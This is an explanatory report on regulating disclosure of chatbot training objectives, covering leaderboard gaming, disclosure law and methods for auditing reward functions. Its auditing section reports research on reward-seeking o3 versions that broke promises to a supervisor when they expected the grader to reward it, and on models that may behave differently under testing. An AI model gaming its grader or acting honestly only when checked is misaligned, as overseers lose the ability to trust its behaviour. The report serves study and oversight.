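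Bypass patients in the two states became 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, judged by their hospital use in the previous year. Heart attack patients did not become healthier. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and healthier patients accounted for the whole increase. Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by more than two points from 9.4%. Hospital spending per patient rose by about 4%. Mortality rose by 0.45 points overall, but this increase was only marginally significant.

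In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates for bypass because of the report cards. Earlier evaluations of New York's programme were favourable because deaths after bypass surgery fell, but they counted only patients who had the operation.

The report cards did some good. Sicker heart attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which the researchers used as a rough sign of quality. But the researchers concluded that the report cards made patients worse off in the short run. The study covers only the first few years, and hospitals may have improved later.

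If a published sycophancy score covered only the answers a chatbot gave, the developer could similarly lower it by refusing to discuss relationships or by sending those conversations to a different model. Lonely users might lose useful help while the score improved. The study's design suggests that the test should start from everyone who asks for personal advice, including those the chatbot refuses, and that someone other than the developer should choose the conversations.

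### A public ranking of chatbots

AI companies already compete on one published score, their rating on LM Arena (now called Arena), the leaderboard that Altman told OpenAI to top in his "code red" memo. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Arena contests between anonymous models and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model before any appeared in the ranking. Meta privately tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4.

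Private testing can raise a company's published score even if all the versions it tests are equally good. Each rating is partly luck because it is based on a limited number of votes, so a company that publishes only its highest rating will tend to publish one that is too high. If 27 identical models had ratings with a standard error of ten points, the highest would on average be about 20 points too high.

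Singh and colleagues checked this on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies did not really differ because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because choosing the highest score exploits this random variation. Arena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. The researchers' simulation relied on an assumed spread of scores, and the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That gain disappears as new votes arrive, though the first days after a launch may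 still matter most for publicity.

Companies can also train for the ranking. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-style questions | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

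The win rate more than doubled and the knowledge score fell slightly, which the researchers read as a sign of overfitting. That conclusion goes a little too far because, as Arena points out, an AI judge decided the wins rather than Arena's users. The model may also have become better at answering ordinary requests, which a multiple-choice knowledge test barely measures. The experiment does show that a large gain on a published score need not bring gains elsewhere. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, but Arena did not dispute that private testing took place.

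The criticism led to some changes. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private result and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several versions privately, but a model tested this way now has a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes after its release. A company that launches a model early on Arena must also confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if the two versions differ.

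OpenAI A/B tested several candidates for its April 2025 update. A disclosure rule that required results only for the released version would leave out how the others compared, so companies should have to report results for every version that reached users.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

For years, Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades were the standard example of successful disclosure. The county introduced the letter grades, which were displayed in restaurant windows, in January 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores had risen and that customers had begun to respond to hygiene. They also estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California.

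Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant hygiene grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that the illness result was cited in 61% of the adoption debates they identified. But when they extended the hospital data from five years to more than two decades, the result did not hold up.

Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, mostly from contaminated eggs. Cases peaked around 1994 and were already falling when grading began. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, it produced a similar apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its grading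 policy. When they corrected the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) said that the fall was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it was not significant compared with the rest of the south, and suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved restaurants in nearby counties, for example if chains raised their standards across the region. That would not explain why cases were falling in both Los Angeles and Orange County by 1996, two years before the grades. The evidence that grades prevented illness is therefore weak. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, so those still stand.

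A later experiment in San Francisco gives better support for disclosure. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive another. The city already had the scores, so the change came from showing them where people choose a restaurant.

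### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure has been a "spectacular failure" because people receive far more information than they can understand or use, and lawmakers keep adding more. Shen and colleagues give the example of American home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and do not stop predatory lending. A page of reward weights would not help a chatbot's users any more than these forms help borrowers.

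Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil offer a more hopeful account, which they call targeted transparency. They studied 18 disclosure policies and agree that many fail, but argue that disclosure works when people get simple facts at the moment of a decision and act on them, which gives companies a reason to change. Their model example was restaurant grading, for which they relied entirely on the evidence from Los Angeles. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had also once praised the grades as an "emblem of simplification", so the re-analysis weakened an example that both sides had accepted. The Yelp experiment still fits the theory, although diners can switch restaurants more easily than users can find a chatbot that was trained differently.

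This dispute is mainly about consumers, but most proposals for chatbots would send the details to auditors, researchers or regulators. These readers have time and training that ordinary users lack, so overload is a much smaller problem for them. Shen and colleagues likewise recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to the public.

Expert readers don't solve every problem, however. Shen and colleagues describe three fallacies in rules on training data, and each also applies to rules on training objectives. One is that lawmakers may assume a disclosure serves their goal when it lacks the necessary facts. For example, a list of reward signals does not show whether a chatbot flatters people.

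Lawmakers may also wrongly assume that companies will report accurately without enforcement. Nutrition labels are a favourite model for AI disclosure, but in random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce its rules on training data. Shen and colleagues expect the state to rely on its unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. They note that a developer may prefer to risk those penalties rather than publish facts that could help someone sue it over copyright or privacy. For the same reason, a developer might not disclose that it rewarded a model for users' approval if users were suing over flattery.

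Disclosure alone may not change what companies do. If every good chatbot is trained for approval, users cannot put much pressure on developers, who then have little reason to change unless a regulator or court acts on the information.

### Which disclosures are hardest to game

| Item | Easy way to game it | A stronger requirement |
|---|---|---|
| List of reward signals | Rename a signal or list every possible one | Report how each launch changed a fixed set of usage measures |
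| Reward weights | Rescale the scores or reward something correlated | Add the scoring rules and a test with the weight changed |
| Product teams' targets | Call a target a milestone or leave it unwritten | Cover any usage figure that managers regularly compare with a plan |
| Sycophancy score | Train on the test or refuse difficult requests | Use unpublished prompts chosen by outsiders, and count refusals |
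| A/B tests before launch | Report only the winner or stop collecting awkward measures | Report every version tested on users, on measures set by the rule |
| Time spent by typical and heavy users | Redefine a "user" or a "session" | Define both terms in the rule |

Lists of signals and targets are the easiest to game, because a company can change the wording without changing anything else. Weights are harder to game, but outsiders would need access to the training system to check them. A sycophancy score falls in between, and its usefulness depends on who writes the test and whether the developer can see it in advance.

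Usage records are much harder to game once the rule defines each metric. A developer can then reduce the hours its heaviest users spend only by changing how they use the product, though it could do that by imposing an unhelpful time limit instead of improving the chatbot. A/B test results are also hard to falsify because the developer relies on them for its own decisions. To mislead a regulator, it would have to keep a second set of figures, and the staff who ran the tests would know.

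## Trade secrets and compelled speech in the courts

Developers most want to keep private the records that are hardest to falsify. They can object that a disclosure rule destroys trade secrets, or that it forces them to speak, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits. Courts have not accepted either objection as a complete defence. The trade secret objection is strongest against rules that make companies publish exact reward weights and full experiment results, while the compelled speech objection is strongest against rules that make them write opinions about the harm they cause.

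### Costly to find, cheap to copy

Suppose one training run and its A/B test together cost $200,000, and a developer finds a good combination of reward weights on its 40th try, after spending $8 million. A rival that reads those weights in a public filing can start with a single run. Knowing the 39 failures would also help the rival avoid repeating them. If rivals can copy every result, developers have less reason to pay for experiments, including those that might find a way to make a model flatter users less.

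The trade secret objection gets stronger as the disclosure gets more useful. Publishing a weight along with the scale of each score and the rule for combining the scores would help a rival about as much as it would help an auditor.

A rival that copied the weights would still lack the reward model and the user data behind it, and the same weights may work differently on another base model. Weights also lose value as companies replace their models. Meta's researchers published both their weights and the resulting loss of helpfulness, so at least one large developer found that disclosure tolerable, though it chose what to reveal and when.

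### What counts as a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, similarly requires that the information have commercial value because it is secret, that its holder take reasonable steps to protect it, and that it not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with such information. The Directive also protects a secret combination of individually well-known parts, which could include a set of reward weights.

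Courts have not ruled on most of the items that a chatbot rule might cover. Applying the two definitions gives roughly these results, assuming that the developer restricts access to its files:

| Item | Can outsiders already learn it? | What a rival would gain | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a common signal, such as thumbs-up clicks | Yes, the practice is well known | Little | Weak |
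| Use of an unusual signal | Usually not | An idea to try | Moderate |
| Reward weights and scales | No | Fewer experiments to run | Strong, but fades with each new model |
| Names of launch metrics | Mostly, since return rates are standard in the industry | Little | Weak |
| Product teams' targets | No | Warning of the company's plans | Moderate until the target date |
| A/B test results | No | Fewer experiments to run | Strong |
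| Sycophancy score of a released model | Yes, by testing the model | Little | Weak |

A trade secret must be valuable because it is kept from people who could profit by using it, such as competitors. A developer that hid an A/B test only because it feared embarrassment, angry customers or lawsuits would have a poor claim. In practice, these fears are hard to separate from competitive motives, because a test that reveals harm to users may also contain information useful to a rival.

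### When a government may publish a secret

A court can uphold a disclosure law even if it covers a valid trade secret. In the United States, the court then considers whether the government has taken private property, which the Fifth Amendment allows only with compensation.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the federal government to get its pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that publishing them can be a taking. The result depended largely on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so Monsanto could reasonably rely on it. After 1978 the law allowed the government to disclose such data, so Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted knowing this.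 The Court added that a company should normally seek compensation afterwards rather than an order blocking the law.

On this reasoning, a chatbot rule is safest if it applies only to models released after the rule takes effect. California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, also covers systems released since January 2022, more than two years before the law was enacted. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that developers of those older systems had no notice of the duty.

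*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is more favourable to companies. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in descending order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to health. A federal appeals court struck the law down as a taking, although the judges in the majority did not agree on the reasoning. The lead opinion rejected the idea that the companies had traded their secrets for a benefit, because permission to sell a legal product in Massachusetts was not a special favour. It also doubted that protecting health required publishing every ingredient.

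A public list of reward signals in order of weight would be much like a list of cigarette ingredients in order of quantity, even without exact numbers. Developers could also cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court said that selling produce across state lines is not a special government benefit. The Court distinguished raisins from Monsanto's dangerous chemicals, so a court might first have to decide whether a chatbot is more like the raisins or the chemicals. A state could avoid most of this uncertainty by having companies send the weights to a regulator that must keep them confidential, because developers would keep their advantage over rivals.

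### Who decides what is secret in the EU

The EU Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it. She asked the credit agency how the check worked, and the agency said the answer was a trade secret.

The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The agency could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, but a complex formula would not be enough, because she might not understand it. If the agency believed the explanation would reveal a secret, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh her rights against the agency's. Austria could not keep a rule that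 generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The judgment interprets data protection law and covers automated decisions that significantly affect a person, so it does not entitle chatbot users to learn reward weights. Its procedure would still suit a disclosure rule, because an official would examine the disputed information instead of accepting the company's description of it. The explanation the Court preferred also resembles a report on how changing a reward weight changes a chatbot's answers.

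Existing transparency laws give companies more control over what the public sees:

| Law | Who gets the full version | What a company must do to keep something from the public |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | AI Office, on request; national authorities through it | Nothing, as the documentation is not public |
| DSA, risk assessments and audits | European Commission and the national regulator | Give them the full text and its reasons for each removal |
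| California SB 53, safety frameworks and reports | Nobody outside the company by default | Describe and justify the redaction, as far as that is safe, and keep the full text for five years |

The AI Act requires authorities to protect the information they obtain with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. Under the DSA's separate procedure for vetted researchers, a company has 15 days to object that a request would expose trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest either another way to provide the data or different data that would serve the purpose.

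Of the three laws, the DSA makes exaggerated claims of secrecy easiest to catch, because officials can compare the public and full versions. Under SB 53, readers learn that something is missing and why, but nobody routinely checks the explanation. AB 2013 has no redaction clause, which may be one reason it was the first of the three to reach an appeals court.

### The First Amendment tests

A company with no trade secret to protect can still object that a law compels it to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out for legislators the three tests American courts use for such laws.

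- Strict scrutiny is the starting point for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
- Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It allows a state to require purely factual and uncontroversial information that is reasonably related to a substantial interest, unless the duty is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

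In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add this because he had little constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts about his service. Courts later applied this reasoning to cigarette warnings and to labels showing where meat came from.

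Since then the "uncontroversial" requirement has become harder to satisfy. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to notices that California required from pregnancy centres, because the notices concerned abortion. Lower courts have extended that reasoning to scientific disputes. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a notice that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines.

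A required warning that a chatbot may cause dependence would resemble the cancer warnings, since researchers have not settled whether heavy use causes harm. A statement that the developer trained its model on thumbs-up clicks does not depend on that debate.

### Why the Ninth Circuit blocked two California laws

The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned AB 587, which required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they moderated content. They had to tell the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with each. A lower court had allowed the requirement under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

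Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the judges saw a difference between publishing an existing policy and describing it in categories chosen by the state. A company that reports how it treats "hate speech" has to take a position on what hate speech is. The judges suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the parts the court had objected to.

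Three weeks before that ruling, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit had blocked part of a California law on children's privacy and safety online. Before offering a new service that children were likely to use, a business had to write a report on how the service's design could harm them, including through exposure to harmful content, and make a plan to reduce the risks. The court applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to "opine on" those risks. It found that the state could have pursued its aim without making companies judge content on its behalf.

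Those reports would have gone only to the state Attorney General, in confidence. The court said that the First Amendment can apply even when the government is the only audience. Confidentiality therefore helps protect trade secrets but does not rule out a First Amendment challenge.

American legislators would struggle to copy the DSA's risk assessments after this ruling. California's SB 1119 already requires chatbot companies to assess risks to children before a release, and a challenger would probably cite *NetChoice v. Bonta* against it. The state could answer that SB 1119 concerns the company's own product, such as whether it discourages users from taking breaks, rather than what other people post. The difference is real, but the company would still have to give its opinion on whether its product is harmful.

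Regulators can also demand records that a company already has. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the FTC require reports under the same law it used for its 2025 orders to chatbot companies, and said an agency may ask for information just to make sure nobody is breaking the law. The case did not consider the First Amendment, but a duty to keep and hand over A/B test results probably carries less legal risk than a duty to write an explanation of them.

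### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The first major test of these principles on AI training is xAI's suit against California, filed on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that its datasets were valuable because they were not public. In a later motion it said that the law "hands competitors a roadmap", Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports. xAI claimed that the law took its property, compelled its speech and was unconstitutionally vague.

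On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes him as accepting that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". But xAI had described its secrets only in general terms, and had not alleged, for example, that its methods of cleaning data were distinctive. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that the Ninth Circuit requires a company to separate its secrets from general knowledge in its field.

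xAI's position was also weaker because its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic had, as Mondaq notes, posted their summaries without suing. xAI has posted one too. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's summary as grouping data into broad sources, including information from users and human trainers. A summary this general reveals little to rivals or to anyone who wants to know what the model learned from thumbs-up clicks. A developer challenging a rule that required it to disclose reward weights could be much more specific about what it would lose.

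The speech claim came closer to succeeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the order at length. Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. xAI had argued that the state's real aim was to influence its models' output by targeting biased data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this, and noted that the remarks about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill.

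Bernal then applied *Central Hudson*, the stricter of the two tests for commercial speech, because the Supreme Court has rarely used the other, *Zauderer*, outside misleading advertising. Even xAI had named *Zauderer* as the right test, and Bernal was inclined to think that AB 2013 met it. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he also said that evidence might later show that they had limited value or that the law demanded too much, and that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning in the end.

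The vagueness claim also failed at this stage. "High-level summary" is imprecise, but the law follows it with a detailed list of topics, and xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. The EU AI Act's phrase "what the model is designed to optimise for" has no such list, so an American law that borrowed the phrase would need to define it.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and asked for strict scrutiny. In its reply brief, according to Popular AI, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California answered that the summaries are facts about a product and that xAI had still not identified a specific secret. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief supporting the state, in which the free speech group argues for a relaxed test whenever a law promotes accurate information about commercial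 products. An advocacy group and 28 scholars and civil society groups also took California's side, in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

The judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI while its case continues, so it may not settle the constitutional questions.

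A rule requiring developers to disclose rewards would raise a harder compelled-speech question than AB 2013 does. Rewards shape how a model speaks, so a developer could argue that they are editorial choices and that the rule is an attempt to change its chatbot's opinions. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage of a case against Character.AI, that the chatbot's output was speech. The company later settled the case.

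### Minnesota's disclosure law

NetChoice makes the editorial argument against Minnesota's law on ranking algorithms and product experiments. According to MediaPost, it argues in its complaint that the First Amendment protects an algorithm even if its purpose is to urge people to "stay on and engage with the product". The Supreme Court has not decided this. It said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform makes protected choices when it applies its own content standards to a feed, but it expressly left open the status of algorithms that respond only to how users behave. A reward for predicted clicks is closer to such an algorithm than to an editor's judgement, but most chatbots are also trained to follow written standards.

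The trade group also claims that the law takes trade secrets without compensation and burdens business outside Minnesota by requiring worldwide data (NetChoice, 2025). The court had not ruled by 29 April 2026 (MPR News, *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota’s social media health warning law*, 2026).

The law's requirement to publish time spent at several percentiles is easier to defend than its requirement to explain how a platform assesses "the quality of content". A platform can calculate the time figures without taking a position. The quality requirement concerns judgements about other people's speech, and NetChoice says the phrase is too vague. The clause on experiments is partly open to the same objections because it also refers to quality. A clause limited to time spent and return visits would avoid them.

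Laws that require warnings have fared worse in court. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that made social media companies tell minors about effects on their health (Bloomberg Law, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). Minnesota has a separate law on pop-up warnings, including one that infinite scrolling "may make it difficult to stop". NetChoice sued over that law as well, and it was on hold on the day it was due to take effect (Hoggard, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*, 2026). In its amended complaint, NetChoice (2026) objects that companies must deliver the state's message when the state has many ways to deliver it itself.

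### Wording that is likeliest to survive

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, to connect each disclosure to the product and its users' choices, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A dispute over two California climate laws suggests that the distinction between facts and judgements matters in practice. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to block either law in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the appeal but let SB 253 go ahead. It gave no reasons, so the difference between measuring emissions and judging risks may not explain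 the result.

For chatbots, the same advice would lead to changes like these:

| Wording at greater risk | Wording likelier to survive |
|---|---|
| Explain whether the chatbot encourages unhealthy dependence | Report daily minutes of use at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles |
| Describe how engagement goals could harm users | List each user-behaviour metric that managers saw before approving the launch, with its value for every version tested |
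| Assess whether the model flatters users excessively | Report the model's score on a named test, with the test's method |
| Warn users that training for approval may affect mental health | State whether training used ratings or choices between answers |

The requirement in the third row is the most open to legal challenge, because someone has to decide which answers count as flattery. A company could object that the state had chosen a test that reflects an opinion, much as the state chose the categories in AB 587. That objection would be weaker if the company could publish its own comments beside the score.

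Legislators also face a conflict between trade secret law and compelled speech law. Sending reward weights only to a regulator protects trade secrets, but it weakens the argument that the disclosure is commercial speech, because Bernal relied on disclosure's value to people choosing a model. A law could reduce this conflict by making the names of signals and metrics public and requiring the developer to keep the weights and full test results as business records that a regulator can inspect.

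## How an outsider could check a disclosed objective

A regulator that can inspect a developer's list of reward weights still has to check whether the list is true and complete. Outside tests can detect a change in a chatbot's behaviour, but they can't establish which reward caused it. For that, an auditor needs the company's training records and a way to confirm that they belong to the model people are using.

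### Why behaviour does not reveal the reward

Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. In the invented example of the flawed business plan, the frank answer scored higher whenever the weight on predicted thumbs-up was below about 0.29. An auditor who saw only that the model was frank could not tell a weight of 0 from one of 0.28. More questions would narrow the range. If the plan had a smaller flaw, so that the flattering answer scored 0.75 for quality instead of 0.6, the flattering answer would score higher at any weight above 0.09. A model that was also frank about this plan was probably trained with a lower weight, but that weight could still be 0.05 rather than zero.

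Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that such ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. They also note that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome. That helps an auditor who cares only about behaviour, but not one who must check whether a company used a particular signal.

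A model may also learn something its developer never rewarded. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, which was right in a fixed share of cases. The researchers then tested whether the model followed wrong suggestions.

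| Share of training suggestions that were right | Runs that ended with a model following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 at each setting |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% or 90% | 2 of 3 at each setting |

Sycophancy in a chatbot therefore does not prove that its developer rewarded users' approval. The three runs at each setting used the same reward and differed only in their random seeds, so even someone with a complete description of the reward could not have predicted which models would become sycophantic.

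The researchers explain the effect with an equation from evolutionary biology, ΔT = Cov(ω, s). Here s is how strongly an answer shows a trait, T is the average of s across the model's answers, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies each answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and one step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, so agreement rises from 50% to 55%, whether or not agreement was rewarded. The experiment used a very small model and easy sums, so it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

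A model can also learn to pursue high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves as its developer intends whenever the grader rewards that behaviour.

To separate the two motives, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and keeping that promise meant failing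 the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. In tests of neutral coding habits, such as the choice of quotation marks, the grader's influence also grew on average over the training run, although the evidence was mixed on some tests. These results cover coding tasks and unreleased versions of one model, so they may not apply to ordinary conversation. But a developer could truthfully disclose that it rewards candour and still end up with a model that is candid only when it expects someone to check.

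### Testing from outside

Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it the same questions before and after an update and compare the answers, but it is hard to tell a real change from chance. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first compares two sets of answers from an unchanged model, which should show no difference. His method can then detect shifts of a few percentage points. He applied it to self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and harmful requests, but it should also work for flattery.

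Detecting a small change between two versions of a model takes many questions. By the standard formula, an auditor needs about 1,800 independent questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flattering answers from 10% to 13%. The auditor needs fewer if both versions answer the same questions. Kaplan found that most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers rather than from the AI judge that scored them, so adding questions helps more than improving the judge.

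An auditor should also test a model with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan took a model that can reason before answering and trained it on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved as if all the advice had been correct, even when three-quarters of it was harmful. Its behaviour with reasoning off, though, worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. Kaplan also could not rule out that a model recognises a test and behaves differently, which could defeat any method based on its answers.

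Auditors also need to test the product that people use. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns in which a simulated user raised conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the connection that software developers use, as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed less through the API than in ChatGPT, though the gap was smaller. OpenAI's documentation presents these API versions as a way to evaluate the chat models. When the researchers tested one API version again two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

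Regular testing can also show whether a change lasts, but a yearly test could miss a month of worse behaviour. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that AI companions' responses in vulnerable conversations drifted over four weeks, and that changes in what users brought up did not explain the drift. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models released at different times and found no substantial upward trend in flattery or agreement.

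Outsiders can detect unannounced updates at lower cost by tracking the probabilities that some APIs report for each word a model writes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that this method can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. The method does not identify what changed, and a company could serve auditors a different model from the one users get. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites research that found software-only tests unreliable for detecting subtle model substitutions.

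Outside tests could expose a developer's false claim that an update had not made its chatbot more flattering, but not a false statement about the cause. The increase in flattery could come from rewarding thumbs-up ratings, a new system prompt or a trait that spread by accident, and the test results would look the same.

### Inferring the objective from answers and scores

An auditor with more access can try to work backwards from a model's answers to the reward it was trained on. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from before the training and one from after. They assume that the probability of the later answer being preferred depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Many rewards fit the same pairs, so the method produces a range of candidates, which narrows as the auditor adds pairs. It also flags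 prompts on which the inferred reward is unreliable.

The researchers tested the method on models trained to be less toxic or more helpful. The method produces a set of weights on numerical features of the text, which a regulator could not easily compare with a written disclosure. *IR³* (2026) takes a similar approach and tries to identify the parts of the inferred reward that encourage a model to exploit flaws in its training.

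Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, produce a list of objectives in plain words. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs the reward scores and a series of copies of the model saved during training. It repeats these steps:

1. Find the prompts on which the objectives discovered so far explain the reward scores worst.
2. Show a language model how the answers to those prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the trend.
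3. Choose the description that most reduces the unexplained part of the scores.
4. Keep it only if a panel of AI judges can apply it consistently and the model's progress on it follows a simple curve.

The method also estimates a weight for each objective. To check the results, the researchers trained new models on the discovered objectives and scored them with the original reward. The new models consistently scored more than 90% as high as the model trained on the original reward, whether the researchers had set the true objectives themselves or used public reward models.

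A fit of 90% can still leave out an objective that matters. In one test, a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness also rewarded "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". That objective had a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.35 for clear practical advice and 0.27 for longer answers. A reward for flattery could have a similarly small weight and still do harm.

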